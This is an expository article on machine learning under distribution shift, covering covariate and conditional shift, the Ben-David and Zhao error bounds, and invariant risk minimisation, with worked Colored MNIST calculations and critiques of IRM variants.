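# Covariate shift, spurious correlation and error bounds for unseen distributions

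## Error bounds for an unseen distribution and where covariate shift enters them

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine learning model is trained on and the data it is later used on. For example, a hospital might use a diagnostic program trained on another hospital's scans, or a spam filter might be used on next year's spam. Error bounds for distribution shift are upper limits on a model's error on the new data, written in terms of quantities that can be at least partly measured beforehand. Many methods for training robust models derive their objectives from these bounds. A common reason models do badly after a shift is that they rely on a spurious correlation, a pattern that helps prediction in the training data but fails or reverses elsewhere.

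The usual illustration is a collection of photographs in which nearly every cow stands on grass and nearly every camel on sand. A program trained on these photographs to tell the animals apart can get almost all of them right from the ground alone, and it will then label a cow on a beach as a camel. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), by Sara Beery, Grant Van Horn and Pietro Perona, opens with the observation that image recognisers that find cows on pasture miss them on beaches. The study's main data came from twenty camera traps, each fixed in one place so that its background hardly changes. Beery and colleagues found excellent performance at the locations used for training and poor performance at new ones.

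Without further assumptions, we can infer nothing from the first collection of photographs about errors on a second. Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues (2019) point out in *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching* that, for any fixed model, one can construct a distribution on which it does badly. The bounds therefore always require a condition on how the two collections are related, and most of the difficulty is in that condition.

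### Source, target and two kinds of shift

A model learns from the *source distribution*, and its error matters on the *target distribution*. Data often come from several distributions, such as one for each hospital or US state, and each distribution is called an *environment* or *domain*. A distribution consists of P(X), how often each input X occurs, and P(Y|X), the probability of each label Y for a given input. The classical bounds assume that labels are either 0 or 1, so a single function f describes P(Y|X), where f(x) is the probability that input x has label 1.

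Under *covariate shift*, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) stays the same. Amos Storkey gives an example in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), a handbook edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. Suppose a model predicts the risk of lung cancer within five years from recent smoking habits. A public smoking ban then changes how much people smoke, but a person with given habits runs the same risk as before. Under *conditional shift*, which many papers call concept shift, P(Y|X) itself changes.

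In the cow example, blurring the photographs can turn covariate shift into conditional shift. If every photograph is sharp, the animal's shape determines the label whatever the ground looks like. P(Y|X) is then the same everywhere and only the mix of photographs varies, which is covariate shift. If the photographs are so blurred that the shape leaves room for doubt, the ground also helps predict the label, and how much it helps depends on where the local cows graze. The same change of habitat then changes P(Y|X), which makes it a conditional shift.

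The shape is a *core feature*, meaning that its relation to the label is stable across environments. The ground is a *spurious feature* because its relation to the label varies. The spurious correlation is still real in the source, and a model that uses it may well make fewer errors there. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss on the pooled training data, regardless of whether a feature's relation to the label is stable elsewhere. Modern models also compute their own features from the raw input. The features on which a model bases its prediction are its *representation*.

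In *domain adaptation*, the learner has labelled source data and unlabelled inputs from the target, whereas in *domain generalisation* it has no target data, and usually only labelled data from several training environments. *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation* (Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf, 2013) motivates this harder problem with the example of classifying cells in blood samples by type. Every patient is a new distribution, and adapting the classifier to each one may take too long for a diagnosis. *Model-Based Domain Generalization* (Robey, Pappas and Hassani, 2021) formulates the goal as a worst-case problem of finding the model whose largest expected loss over all possible environments is smallest, given samples from only a few of them.

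### The bound of 2010

Most later work starts from a theorem by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Write err_S(h) and err_T(h) for the probability that a model h mislabels an input from the source and from the target. For every model h in a class H (all linear classifiers, for example),

err_T(h) ≤ err_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T) + λ

The first term is the source error. The second, the *divergence term*, measures how far apart the source and target inputs are relative to H. Any two models in H disagree on some share of source inputs and some share of target inputs. The largest gap between those two shares, over all pairs of models, is ½ d_HΔH. If H contains one rule that classifies by the animal's shape and another that classifies by the ground, and they disagree on 1% of source photographs and 40% of target photographs, the divergence term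 is at least 0.39.

The last term, λ, is the *joint error term*, the lowest sum of source and target error that any one model in H can reach. If g is the model that reaches it, then λ = err_S(g) + err_T(g).

The proof needs only the triangle inequality. Write err_T(h, g) for the probability that h and g disagree on a target input. Whenever h is wrong, either g is wrong too or the two models disagree, and so:

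1. err_T(h) ≤ err_T(g) + err_T(h, g).
2. By the definition of the divergence, err_T(h, g) exceeds err_S(h, g) by at most ½ d_HΔH. Hence err_T(h) ≤ err_T(g) + err_S(h, g) + ½ d_HΔH.
3. On the source, h and g can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so err_S(h, g) ≤ err_S(h) + err_S(g). Hence err_T(h) ≤ err_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH + err_T(g) + err_S(g), and the last two terms add up to λ.

The argument relates the source labels to the target labels only through the model g, so every difference in labelling ends up in g's errors. λ is therefore large if the labels have changed so much that no model could fit both distributions. It is also large if the labels have not changed but H is too limited to express them, for instance because its models take only the average colour of a photograph as input.

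### Which terms can one estimate?

The learner can estimate the source error from its labelled source data. Estimating the divergence takes only unlabelled inputs from both distributions, which is the main reason for defining it through a class of models. Ben-David and colleagues also prove a cruder bound with the variation distance, the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event. Nobody can estimate that distance accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. The divergence avoids this problem because it covers only events that models of limited complexity can pick out.

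In practice, one estimates the divergence by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the classifier's error rate is e, the estimate is 2(1 − 2e), which is 2 if it separates the two perfectly and 0 if it does no better than chance. This proxy tends to underestimate the divergence because it uses single models where the theorem uses pairs, and because finding the best linear separator is computationally intractable.

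The theorem also adds a correction for finite samples. With m unlabelled inputs from each distribution and a class of VC dimension d (the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way), the correction is 4√((2d ln 2m + ln(2/δ))/m), and the bound then holds with probability 1 − δ. Ben-David and colleagues tested their theory on Amazon product reviews, with d = 1,601 and between 5,000 and 6,000 unlabelled reviews per type of product. With m = 6,000 the correction is about 9, so the bound guarantees nothing about an error rate that cannot exceed 1. They reasoned that the unlabelled samples were large enough to leave the correction out of their experiment, and they did not present the resulting curves as numerical estimates of error. The curves had much the same shape as the measured errors, and more distant sources gave higher target error, so the bound was still useful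 there for comparing options.

λ is a different matter, since it contains a target error and so requires target labels. Ben-David and colleagues are frank about the circularity: with enough labelled target data to estimate λ well, there would be no need to adapt a source model in the first place. For the reviews they argue that λ is negligible, because one good classifier for all products probably exists, which gives positive words positive weight and negative words negative weight. Then they ignore it. The argument is sensible for reviews, but it rests on knowledge of language and not on anything measured in the target.

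Source error and divergence together make up the *observable part* of the bound.

### A bound with the change in labelling written out

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, replace λ by a term that refers to the labels alone. With f_S and f_T for the labelling functions P(Y=1|X) in source and target, their bound is

err_T(h) ≤ err_S(h) + d(S, T) + min{ E_S|f_S − f_T| , E_T|f_S − f_T| }

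For models that output 0 or 1, the divergence d(S, T) equals ½ d_HΔH above. The new part is the *labelling disagreement term*, which is the average difference between the two labelling functions over source inputs or over target inputs, whichever average is smaller. The 2010 paper already had such a term in its cruder bound, next to the variation distance, with the remark that one would expect it to be small.

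Under covariate shift f_S = f_T, so the labelling disagreement term is zero and the bound is observable. Zhao and colleagues conclude that matching the input distributions while keeping the source error small is then sufficient.

That conclusion needs a condition that the theorem leaves out. The theorem is stated for any class H, but its proof replaces the disagreement between h and a true labelling function on the target with their disagreement on the source, and adds the divergence to bound the difference. The divergence covers only pairs of models in H, so this step is valid if the true labelling functions belong to H but can fail otherwise. Suppose H contains only two models, "always cow" and "always camel". They disagree with each other on every photograph, and each disagrees with itself on none, so the divergence between any two distributions is zero. Suppose also that every photograph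 has the same label in source and target, and that camels make up 10% of the source and 90% of the target. "Always cow" then has a source error of 0.1 and a target error of 0.9, but the three terms of the bound add up to only 0.1.

The 2010 bound also holds in this example, but it is useless. Each model's errors on the two distributions sum to 1, so λ = 1 and the bound is 1.1, which exceeds the largest possible error. The version with the variation distance holds too. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2* of a course at Columbia, states it with the distance added once, not doubled. Here the distance is at least 0.8, because the probability that the photograph shows a camel differs by that much between the distributions. The bound is therefore at least 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9, which is the true error. However, the variation distance cannot be estimated reliably from samples.

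Under covariate shift the labelling disagreement term is zero, but λ is small only if H also contains a model close to the true labelling and the labels are nearly free of noise. If a tenth of all labels are random errors, even the best model is wrong on a tenth of the source and a tenth of the target, so λ is 0.2 without any change in labelling.

### How the assumption came in

The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira coined the term covariate shift for the title of his 2000 paper, *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, according to his own account in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*. Statisticians had long known that the way one samples a population can distort the data. Shimodaira took the special case in which sampling distorts only the distribution of the inputs, and asked what happens to a model that is too simple to represent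 the true relationship between inputs and outputs.

Covariate shift has little effect if the model is not too simple. Tian (2024) explains why in *Lecture 3*. If some parameter value describes P(Y|X) correctly, it gives the lowest expected loss for every input, and therefore the lowest average loss over any mix of inputs, whether source or target. In linear regression with a correct model, the squared error on the target is the unavoidable noise plus a term that shrinks like one over the number of examples. Covariate shift matters more when the model is too simple, for example when a straight line is fitted to a curve. The best line then depends on where along the curve the inputs lie, so a line fitted to the source inputs may be poor for the target inputs. Shimodaira's remedy was to weight each training example by how common its input is in the target relative to the source. In this literature,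 the assumption of covariate shift was thus paired from the start with a statement about the model class.

In his comments at the end of the same handbook, Shai Ben-David, the first author of the 2010 paper, writes that the covariate shift assumption is "practically vacuous" when taken alone. With photographs, or any other rich input, the same input hardly ever occurs in both the training and the test data, so any labels on the test data are compatible with one fixed labelling function. All training examples could have label 1 and all test examples label 0, because the source covers one region of inputs and the target another. Restricting the labelling function, for instance to one that a linear rule approximates well, gives the assumption content. So does *support overlap*, the condition that every kind of input found in the target also occurs in the source.

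*Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2006), the forerunner of the 2010 paper, assumes that source and target share a single labelling rule, so covariate shift is part of its set-up. Its bound also includes λ, and the paper concedes that one can construct cases in which a rule looks simple on the source but is far from every model in H on the target. It maintains that such cases do not occur in realistic problems if H is rich enough. The 2010 paper drops the shared rule and names this as one of its differences from the work on covariate shift. It allows labelling to change, provided that some model is good on both source and target. The 2010 bound therefore does not assume covariate shift, and it remains true however much the labelling changes, because λ accounts for the change.

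### From the bound to the methods

The assumption comes up again when people turn the bound into a method. The 2006 paper already proposed learning a representation that directly minimises a combination of training error and divergence. It also reported a part-of-speech tagging experiment with three ready-made representations, using about 2,500 labelled words from the *Wall Street Journal* as the source and abstracts of biomedical papers as the target.

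| Representation | Training loss on source | Estimated divergence | Error on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 0.003 | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| Random projection to 200 dimensions | 0.254 | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence learning | 0.07 | 0.211 | 21.6% |

A linear classifier trained to distinguish newspaper text from medical text was wrong about 5% of the time at a divergence of 1.796 and about 45% of the time at 0.211. Random projection makes the two sources harder to tell apart but also removes most of the grammatical information, so a low divergence alone is little evidence of a low target error. Structural correspondence learning relates words to a small set of "pivot" features that are frequent in both kinds of text. It keeps both observable terms in the bound low and has the lowest target error.

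The margin over the original features is modest, at under four points, even though half the divergence fell from about 0.9 to 0.1. The bound is only an upper limit, so a large bound does not show that a model will fail. Part-of-speech tagging is also a favorable case. Whether a word is a noun depends on general properties of English that newspapers and medical abstracts share, so there is good reason to believe that λ is small.

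Zhao and colleagues describe the many later methods that learn such representations with neural networks as minimising the first two terms of the 2010 bound. The objective leaves out λ because it cannot be estimated without target labels. If the representation and the hypothesis class are fixed, λ is the same for every h, so leaving it out does not affect which h comes out best. If the method also chooses the representation, λ varies with that choice, and a step that lowers the divergence can raise λ by a larger amount. The inequality still holds after such a step, but the bound may have risen even though the sum of its first two terms has fallen. Anyone who relies on the method therefore has to assume that training will find features for which λ is small. Covariate shift in the raw inputs does not guarantee this, since two inputs with different labels can end up with the same features.

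Work on domain generalisation sometimes states the covariate shift assumption explicitly and sometimes introduces it without saying so when applying a theorem. Robey and colleagues explicitly assume that environments differ only through a transformation of the input, as when hospitals stain the same tissue in different colours, and that P(Y|X) is the same in all of them. They add that other well-known datasets violate this assumption. Muandet and colleagues make the weaker assumption that P(Y|X) "is stable or varies smoothly" with P(X), so that environments with similar input distributions have similar labelling. This allows some conditional shift, but excludes cases where the labelling changes while the input distribution stays much the same. Their algorithm looks for features that make the training environments more alike while preserving the relation between input and label.

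The main theorem of Albuquerque and colleagues contains a labelling disagreement term. In the remark that follows, they set this term to zero because covariate shift is the usual assumption in the field, and their algorithm minimises only quantities that can be estimated from source data. They report that the algorithm also did well in experiments where the assumption probably fails. These results are encouraging, but something other than the theorem has to explain them.

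### Why "unseen" is harder than "unlabelled"

With unlabelled target data, a learner can at least measure the divergence. Ben-David and colleagues also show that, with several sources, weighting them so that their mixture resembles the target can tighten the bound. Choosing these weights requires target inputs. In domain generalisation the learner has none, so it has to guess the divergence term as well.

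The theorem of Albuquerque and colleagues shows what the guess consists of. Consider all mixtures of the training environments, and let the one closest to the unseen environment U have weights π₁, π₂ and so on. Then

err_U(h) ≤ Σ πᵢ errᵢ(h) + γ + ε + labelling disagreement

Here errᵢ(h) is the error in training environment i, ε is the largest divergence between any two training environments, and γ is the divergence between U and that closest mixture. Like the bound of Zhao and colleagues, this one needs a hypothesis class that can express the true labelling. The learner can estimate ε but not γ. The weights πᵢ are also unknown, so the only safe bound on the first term is the error in the worst training environment.

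ε and γ need have nothing to do with each other. Say that 80% of the photographs in one training environment show grass, and 90% in another. On this event the two differ by ten percentage points, and every mixture of them lies between 80% and 90%. An unseen environment with 10% grass is seventy points from the nearest mixture, and no amount of photographs from the first two would reveal it.

The algorithm nonetheless tries to reduce ε. It trains an encoder, a network that computes the representation, so that other networks cannot tell which training environment an example came from. Under covariate shift, it is not obvious why this should help. If U is an exact mixture of the training environments and the labelling is the same everywhere, the error on U is the average of the training errors, weighted by the mixture proportions. Albuquerque and colleagues keep ε in their corollary for this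 case, but the inequality holds without it. If U is not such a mixture, γ accounts for the difference between the training errors and the error on U. The reason for matching the training environments must therefore be that an encoder that removes the differences among them will also remove the differences between them and U. That may be true when U differs from the training environments in the same ways as they differ from each other, for example in the colour of a stain. If U differs in a new way, matching the training environments gives no control over γ.

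More varied data is the more direct route. *Domain-Specific Risk Minimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) has a bound with a similar gap between the target and mixtures of the sources. According to the paper, closing that gap takes diverse data or strong data augmentation (artificially altering the training inputs). Again, we cannot determine from the training environments how much diversity is enough. Muandet and colleagues and Albuquerque and colleagues both assume that environments are drawn at random from some distribution over environments. Under that assumption, the training environments are a sample, and the next one will resemble them on average. But each environment counts as a single observation, so a study with a million X-rays from three hospitals has only three observations of environments.

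## Coloured digits with noisy labels: the relation between image and label changes

Colored MNIST has only two training environments and one test environment, and it is simple enough that we can work out every term of the bounds by hand. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, built it from MNIST, a standard collection of grayscale images of handwritten digits. They wanted a task on which a spurious feature predicts the label better than the core feature does. They made each example in three steps:

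1. The image gets a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. With probability 25%, the label flips. The result is the final label Y, which the model has to predict in training and at test time.
3. The image gets the colour that matches its final label (red for 1, green for 0), except that with some probability it gets the other colour. That probability is 20% in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment.

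Colour, the spurious feature, therefore agrees with the label in 80% of the images in one training set and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test images. The digit's shape, the core feature, agrees with the label in 75% of the images in all three sets.

The noise in step 2 has the same effect as the blur in the cow photographs. Because the colour depends on the final label, it helps predict that label even for someone who reads every digit perfectly, and how it does so varies with the environment. Without the noise, the digit would determine the label and the images would satisfy covariate shift, as in the next section.

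### The same image with a different label

Suppose a model can read the digits perfectly, so each image reduces to two bits, shape and colour. Pooling the two training environments equally gives a source in which colour agrees with the label 85% of the time.

Take a red 7, which has shape 1 and colour 1. Among source images with label 1, a share of 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375 have this combination. Among those with label 0, the share is 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375, because both bits have to disagree with the label. The two labels are equally common, so P(Y=1 | shape 1, colour 1) = 0.6375 / 0.675 ≈ 0.94. In the target the two shares are 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.075 and 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.225, and the probability is 0.25. The same calculation gives the other rows:

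| Shape | Colour | Share of source | Share of target | P(Y=1) in source | P(Y=1) in target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (red) | 33.75% | 15% | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 (green) | 16.25% | 35% | 0.35 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 1 (red) | 16.25% | 35% | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0 (green) | 33.75% | 15% | 0.06 | 0.75 |

In every row, P(Y|X) crosses one half between the two distributions, so the covariate shift assumption fails for the images themselves. Support overlap holds, since all four combinations occur in both distributions. Shimodaira's weighting of the source images would change the share of each combination but not its label probabilities, so the best prediction for each source combination would still be the label associated with its colour.

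### What the bound gives for the two rules

Let H contain all 16 rules that assign a 0 or a 1 to each of the four combinations of shape and colour. Shape and colour match in 67.5% of source images and 30% of target images. No event differs more in probability between the two distributions, so the divergence term is 0.375. The term λ is the lowest sum of source and target error for any rule in H. The shape rule achieves this, with an error of 0.25 on each distribution, so λ = 0.5.

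| Rule | Source error | Divergence term | λ | Bound | True target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the colour | 0.15 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 1.025 | 0.90 |
| Predict the shape | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 1.125 | 0.25 |

The bound of Ben-David and colleagues holds for both rules, but it is vacuous because its values exceed 1. It also ranks the rules in the wrong order, because the source error is the only term that differs between them. Both problems remain when λ is replaced with the labelling disagreement term of Zhao and colleagues. On two bits that term is about 0.64, and the bounds become 1.17 and 1.27.

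### Colour alone or shape alone

A method that learns a representation can also discard one of the bits, colour or shape. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, give the divergence an adjustable weight in the usual objective. Red and green images are equally common in both the source and the target, and so are the two shape classes. Either bit alone therefore has a divergence of exactly zero. The objective selects colour at any weight, because the source error is 0.15 for colour and 0.25 for shape.

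| Representation | Observable part | λ | Bound with λ | Labelling disagreement | Bound with disagreement | True target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour alone | 0.15 | 0.95 | 1.10 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Shape alone | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Anyone monitoring the training would see a low source error and perfectly matched features, even though the resulting model is wrong on 90% of the target. The problem shows up only in λ, which the objective leaves out. With colour alone, λ rises to 0.95. The colour rule has a source error of 0.15 and a target error of 0.90, and the best compromise is the reversed colour rule, with errors of 0.85 and 0.10. The method would have chosen shape if it had been able to include λ.

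The labelling disagreement term does even better, since it makes the bound exact for both rules. A red image has label 1 with probability 0.85 in the source and 0.10 in the target, and the difference of 0.75 equals the drop in the colour rule's accuracy. For shape, the corresponding probability is 0.75 in both, so the shape rule's accuracy does not change. However, calculating the 0.10 requires target labels.

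Unlabelled target images cannot show whether colour or shape predicts the label better. In a hypothetical second target, the label could agree with the colour 75% of the time and with the shape only 10% of the time. Shape and colour would still match in 30% of the images, and each of their four combinations would be exactly as common as in the real target. The two targets look the same without labels, yet the colour rule is wrong on 90% of the real target and 25% of the hypothetical one, while the shape rule is wrong on 25% and 90% respectively. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, makes the general argument that two targets can be compatible with the same source data and require different predictions, so no learner trained only on the source can guarantee a low error on both. It also describes a recent response, testable learning, in which the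 learner may reject the target sample when it cannot guarantee that a predictor is accurate. With pooled data from Colored MNIST, a careful learner would have to reject the target sample.

Pooling the training environments hides a difference between colour and shape. The reliability of colour is 80% in one environment and 90% in the other, while the reliability of shape is 75% in both.

### Invariant risk minimisation

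Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method for which Arjovsky and colleagues designed the dataset, relies on this difference. It divides a model into a representation Φ and a classifier w that takes the representation as its input. The aim is a representation for which one and the same classifier is the best possible in every training environment. With Rᵉ for the average loss in environment e, the problem is to

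minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, subject to the condition that w minimises Rᵉ(·∘Φ) in every training environment e.

For the squared and cross-entropy losses, the best classifier outputs the average label at each value of the representation. The condition therefore requires E[Y | Φ(X) = h] to be the same in all training environments at every value h that they share. With labels of 0 and 1, this is the covariate shift assumption applied to the features instead of the raw input. IRM searches for features on which covariate shift holds, whereas the methods of the previous section assume that it holds.

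On Colored MNIST, the condition rules out using colour alone, because a red image has label 1 with probability 0.8 in one training environment and 0.9 in the other. It also rules out using colour and shape together, because a red 7 has label 1 with probability 0.92 in the first and 0.96 in the second. Shape alone satisfies the condition, since a 7 has label 1 with probability 0.75 in both. A representation that discards all information also satisfies it but has a higher loss, so IRM selects shape.

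This works only because the loss depends on the model's predicted probabilities. If the loss only counted errors, "red means 1" would be the best use of colour in both training environments, so colour would pass the test and be selected for its lower error.

The condition is hard to impose on a neural network, because checking it in each environment is an optimisation problem of its own. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore propose an approximation, IRMv1. It fixes the classifier as multiplication by the number 1 and adds a penalty that measures whether some other number would have been better:

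minimise Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + c · (∂Rᵉ(w·Φ)/∂w at w = 1)² ] over Φ.

The weight c sets the balance between predicting well and being invariant. (Papers on IRM usually write λ for it, which has nothing to do with the joint error term.)

A small calculation shows how the penalty works. The labels are −1 and +1, and the loss is half the squared difference between output and label. A model that uses colour alone outputs t for red and −t for green. In an environment where colour agrees with the label with probability a, the derivative in the penalty is t(t − (2a − 1)). It is zero at t = 0.6 in the first training environment and at t = 0.8 in the second, so only t = 0 makes it zero in both. Ordinary training on colour would give t = 0.7, where the derivatives are 0.07 and −0.07. For a model that uses shape alone, both derivatives are zero at t = 0.5.

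The signal is weak, though. Summed over the two environments, the loss is 0.51 for the colour model and 0.75 for the shape model, while the colour model's squared derivatives add up to less than 0.01. So the shape model scores better than this colour model only when the weight c is above about 25.

### The original results

Arjovsky and colleagues trained small neural networks and averaged the accuracy over ten runs.

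| Training method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grayscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Perfect use of shape (calculated) | 75% | 75% |

Ordinary training comes close to the pure colour rule, which would score 85% in training and 10% in testing. No rule can exceed 85% on fresh images from the pooled source, so the last two points of training accuracy presumably come from memorising individual examples. IRM recovers most of the test accuracy without any information about which feature is spurious, but still falls six points short of a model given images without colour. Arjovsky and colleagues found that IRM's outputs were not perfectly invariant, especially at the extremes, and suspected that this was because too few examples lay there.

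Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the original study chose the settings for IRM by performance on the test environment as well as the training environments, and chose those for ordinary training arbitrarily. The 66.9% therefore shows that a good setting exists, but someone without labelled target data would still have to find it. When Kamath and colleagues drew the settings at random, IRMv1 still clearly beat ordinary training on the original task. However, the run that best met the IRMv1 objective on the training data had a notably worse test loss than a model that always outputs zero.

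Arjovsky and colleagues mention another solution to their task, which is to match the distribution of features across environments within each label rather than overall. This rules out colour, because 80% of label-1 images are red in one training environment and 90% in the other, but keeps shape, whose distribution within each label is the same in both. The method works here because the mix of digits and the mix of labels happen to be the same in all environments, and it would fail if the mix of digits changed.

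### What the theory guarantees

The guarantee for IRM concerns linear regression. In an example from the original paper, a variable X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂. The variance of X₁, and of the noise in Y, is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other, while the noise in X₂ always has variance 1. Predicting Y from X₁ gives a coefficient of 1 in both environments. Predicting Y from X₁ and X₂ gives X₂ a coefficient of 10/11 in one environment and 20/21 in the other. The regression on both variables fits better but is not invariant, and it fails badly if an intervention sets X₂ to an arbitrary value.

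The theorem covers inputs that mix such variables. It assumes Y is a linear function of hidden core variables plus zero-mean noise that is independent of them. The observed d-dimensional input is a linear mixture of the core variables and other variables, which may be related to the core variables and the noise in any way. Suppose a linear representation of rank r supports an invariant predictor in the training environments. If there are more than d − r + d/r of these environments and they are not degenerate, the predictor is invariant in every environment. With ten input dimensions and a representation of rank five, that means more than seven training environments.

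Two-bit data like those above do not satisfy these assumptions because, as Kamath and colleagues note, flipping a sign is not the same as adding independent noise. The theorem also does not cover neural networks. Arjovsky and colleagues say they could not formulate a nonlinear version, and they leave open whether non-invariant models could have both a low loss and a low penalty. Most of the later criticism answers that question.

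### More spurious features than environments

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies classification in a model where the core features cluster around a mean that depends only on the label, while k spurious features cluster around a mean that depends on both the label and the environment. When the input is a linear function of these features and the model is also linear, IRM recovers the best invariant predictor if there are more than k training environments, but its optimum relies on spurious features if there are k or fewer.

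For a weighted combination of k spurious features to have the same relation to the label in every training environment, its k weights must satisfy one equation per environment. With at most k environments (and linearly independent means), a solution exists. The combination then passes the invariance test and lowers the training loss, so IRM uses it instead of relying on the core features alone. But its relation to the label may change in a new environment. Colored MNIST avoids this problem because it has two environments and only one spurious bit. Photographs from different countries differ in many ways, and few datasets have that many environments.

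For nonlinear models the result is more drastic. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only core features near the training data and matches the ordinarily trained predictor everywhere else. Its penalty is exponentially small in k, so its objective value is almost the same as the ideal predictor's. In a test environment far enough from the training environments, it makes the same predictions as the ordinarily trained predictor on almost every input. If the spurious correlations there reverse strongly enough, it is wrong nearly all the time. The theorem shows that such a predictor exists and that the objective does not exclude it, but not that training would find it. Kamath and colleagues observe that the construction also needs environments that barely overlap. They cite work by Ahuja, Wang and others arguing that IRM has an advantage over ordinary training only when the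 inputs of the environments overlap substantially. In Colored MNIST every combination of shape and colour occurs in every environment, so there is no unfamiliar region in which a model could switch to colour.

### A failure on two bits

Kamath and colleagues found a failure that can occur without many dimensions or missing overlap. They kept the two-bit data but made shape the better predictor in training. Shape now disagrees with the label 10% of the time, while colour disagrees 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other. At test time colour disagrees with the label 90% of the time. They solved each objective exactly, with unlimited data and labels of −1 and +1.

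| Method | Output for shape +1, colour +1 | Output for shape +1, colour −1 | Training losses | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM as first defined | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with an unlimited penalty | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 relies on colour more than ordinary training does, and increasing the penalty makes this worse. This happens because IRM as first defined requires each output value to be correct on average in every environment, while the IRMv1 penalty measures only whether multiplying all the outputs by a common factor would reduce the loss. A model can therefore avoid the penalty by being too confident when the colour matches the shape and not confident enough when it does not, if the two errors balance in every environment.

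Because the task is symmetric, two numbers describe each candidate model, and the models with zero penalty in a given environment form a curve in the plane of those numbers. The curves for all environments pass through the same four points. One is the constant zero, another is the shape predictor, and the other two use colour. IRMv1 arrives at one of the two that use colour because its training loss is lower. Adding environments does not help if colour disagrees with the label less than 28% of the time in each of them. This answers the question that Arjovsky and colleagues left open.

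The sign of the output still follows the shape in all three models in the table, so each model is wrong on 10% of the test images. The problem is how confident their predictions are. Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on the corresponding version of Colored MNIST and found that IRMv1 and ordinary training had about the same test loss, although the calculation had predicted that IRMv1 would do worse.

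The exact condition is also sensitive to sampling. With three training environments, in which shape disagrees with the label 25% of the time and colour 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, the condition leads to the shape predictor. If these figures change by half a percentage point or less, as they would in a finite sample, only the constant zero satisfies it. The weight c therefore has to be large enough to penalise the use of colour but not so large that the model outputs zero for every image, and there is no principled way to choose it from the training data.

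Even the ideal version of IRM can select the worse of two features. In another of their examples, two features are both invariant. One has a loss of 0.47 in every environment, while the other's loss varies between environments and is lower in training. IRM selects the second, which has the higher worst-case loss.

### Changing the measure of invariance

Several proposals replace the penalty. Huh and Baidya, in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022), reverse the condition by requiring the average output for a given label, E[f(X) | Y], to be the same in all environments. We can see why this helps on the two-bit data. Let p be the output when shape and colour are both +1, and q the output when shape is +1 and colour is −1. Flipping both bits reverses the sign of the output. If shape and colour disagree with the label with probabilities s and b, the average output for label +1 is p(1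 − s − b) + q(b − s). This stays the same as b varies only if p = q, so the model must ignore colour and the two extra solutions of IRMv1 disappear.

Huh and Baidya's experiments are consistent with this. On one version of Colored MNIST, the test loss was 1.44 for ordinary training, 0.69 for IRMv1 and 0.64 to 0.66 for their method, compared with 0.58 for an oracle. A model that always predicts 50% has a cross-entropy loss of 0.69, so IRMv1 had removed the dependence on colour without learning to use the shape. On a second version, where the oracle's loss was 0.24, their method reached 0.29 with the better of two optimisation procedures and IRMv1 reached 0.47. However, the condition resembles matching features within each label and has a similar weakness if the mix of digits changes.

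Risk extrapolation (REx) penalises differences in the loss itself between environments. In the earlier calculation, the colour model has losses of 0.325 and 0.185, and the shape model has 0.375 in both, so REx would also favour shape. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) gives each environment its own classifier and looks for an equilibrium among them. It reports accuracy similar to or better than that of the original method, with much less variation between runs. However, Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their negative results to REx and other alternatives that existed at the time.

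Yoshida and Naganuma (2024), in *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration*, compare several variants and conclude that none generally surpasses well-tuned ordinary training. The variant that penalises the variance of the features came closest to equal calibration across environments, meaning that its stated confidence was about equally reliable in each. They also found that test accuracy on Colored MNIST rises as training accuracy falls, and took this as a sign that the variants had not learned invariant features. That does not follow on this dataset, because colour is the better predictor in the training environments. Even a perfectly invariant model would reach only 75% training accuracy there, compared with 85% for a model that relies on colour.

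### Where IRM stands in 2026

Success on Colored MNIST also depends on how the data is divided into environments. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) gave each label two colours and formed environments in two ways, one of which used colour proportions of 60:40 and 40:60. IRM did no better than ordinary training in any of these tests, although a grayscale model worked perfectly. If the two labels share no colours, as the design suggests, colour identifies the label in every environment, so IRM has no instability to detect.

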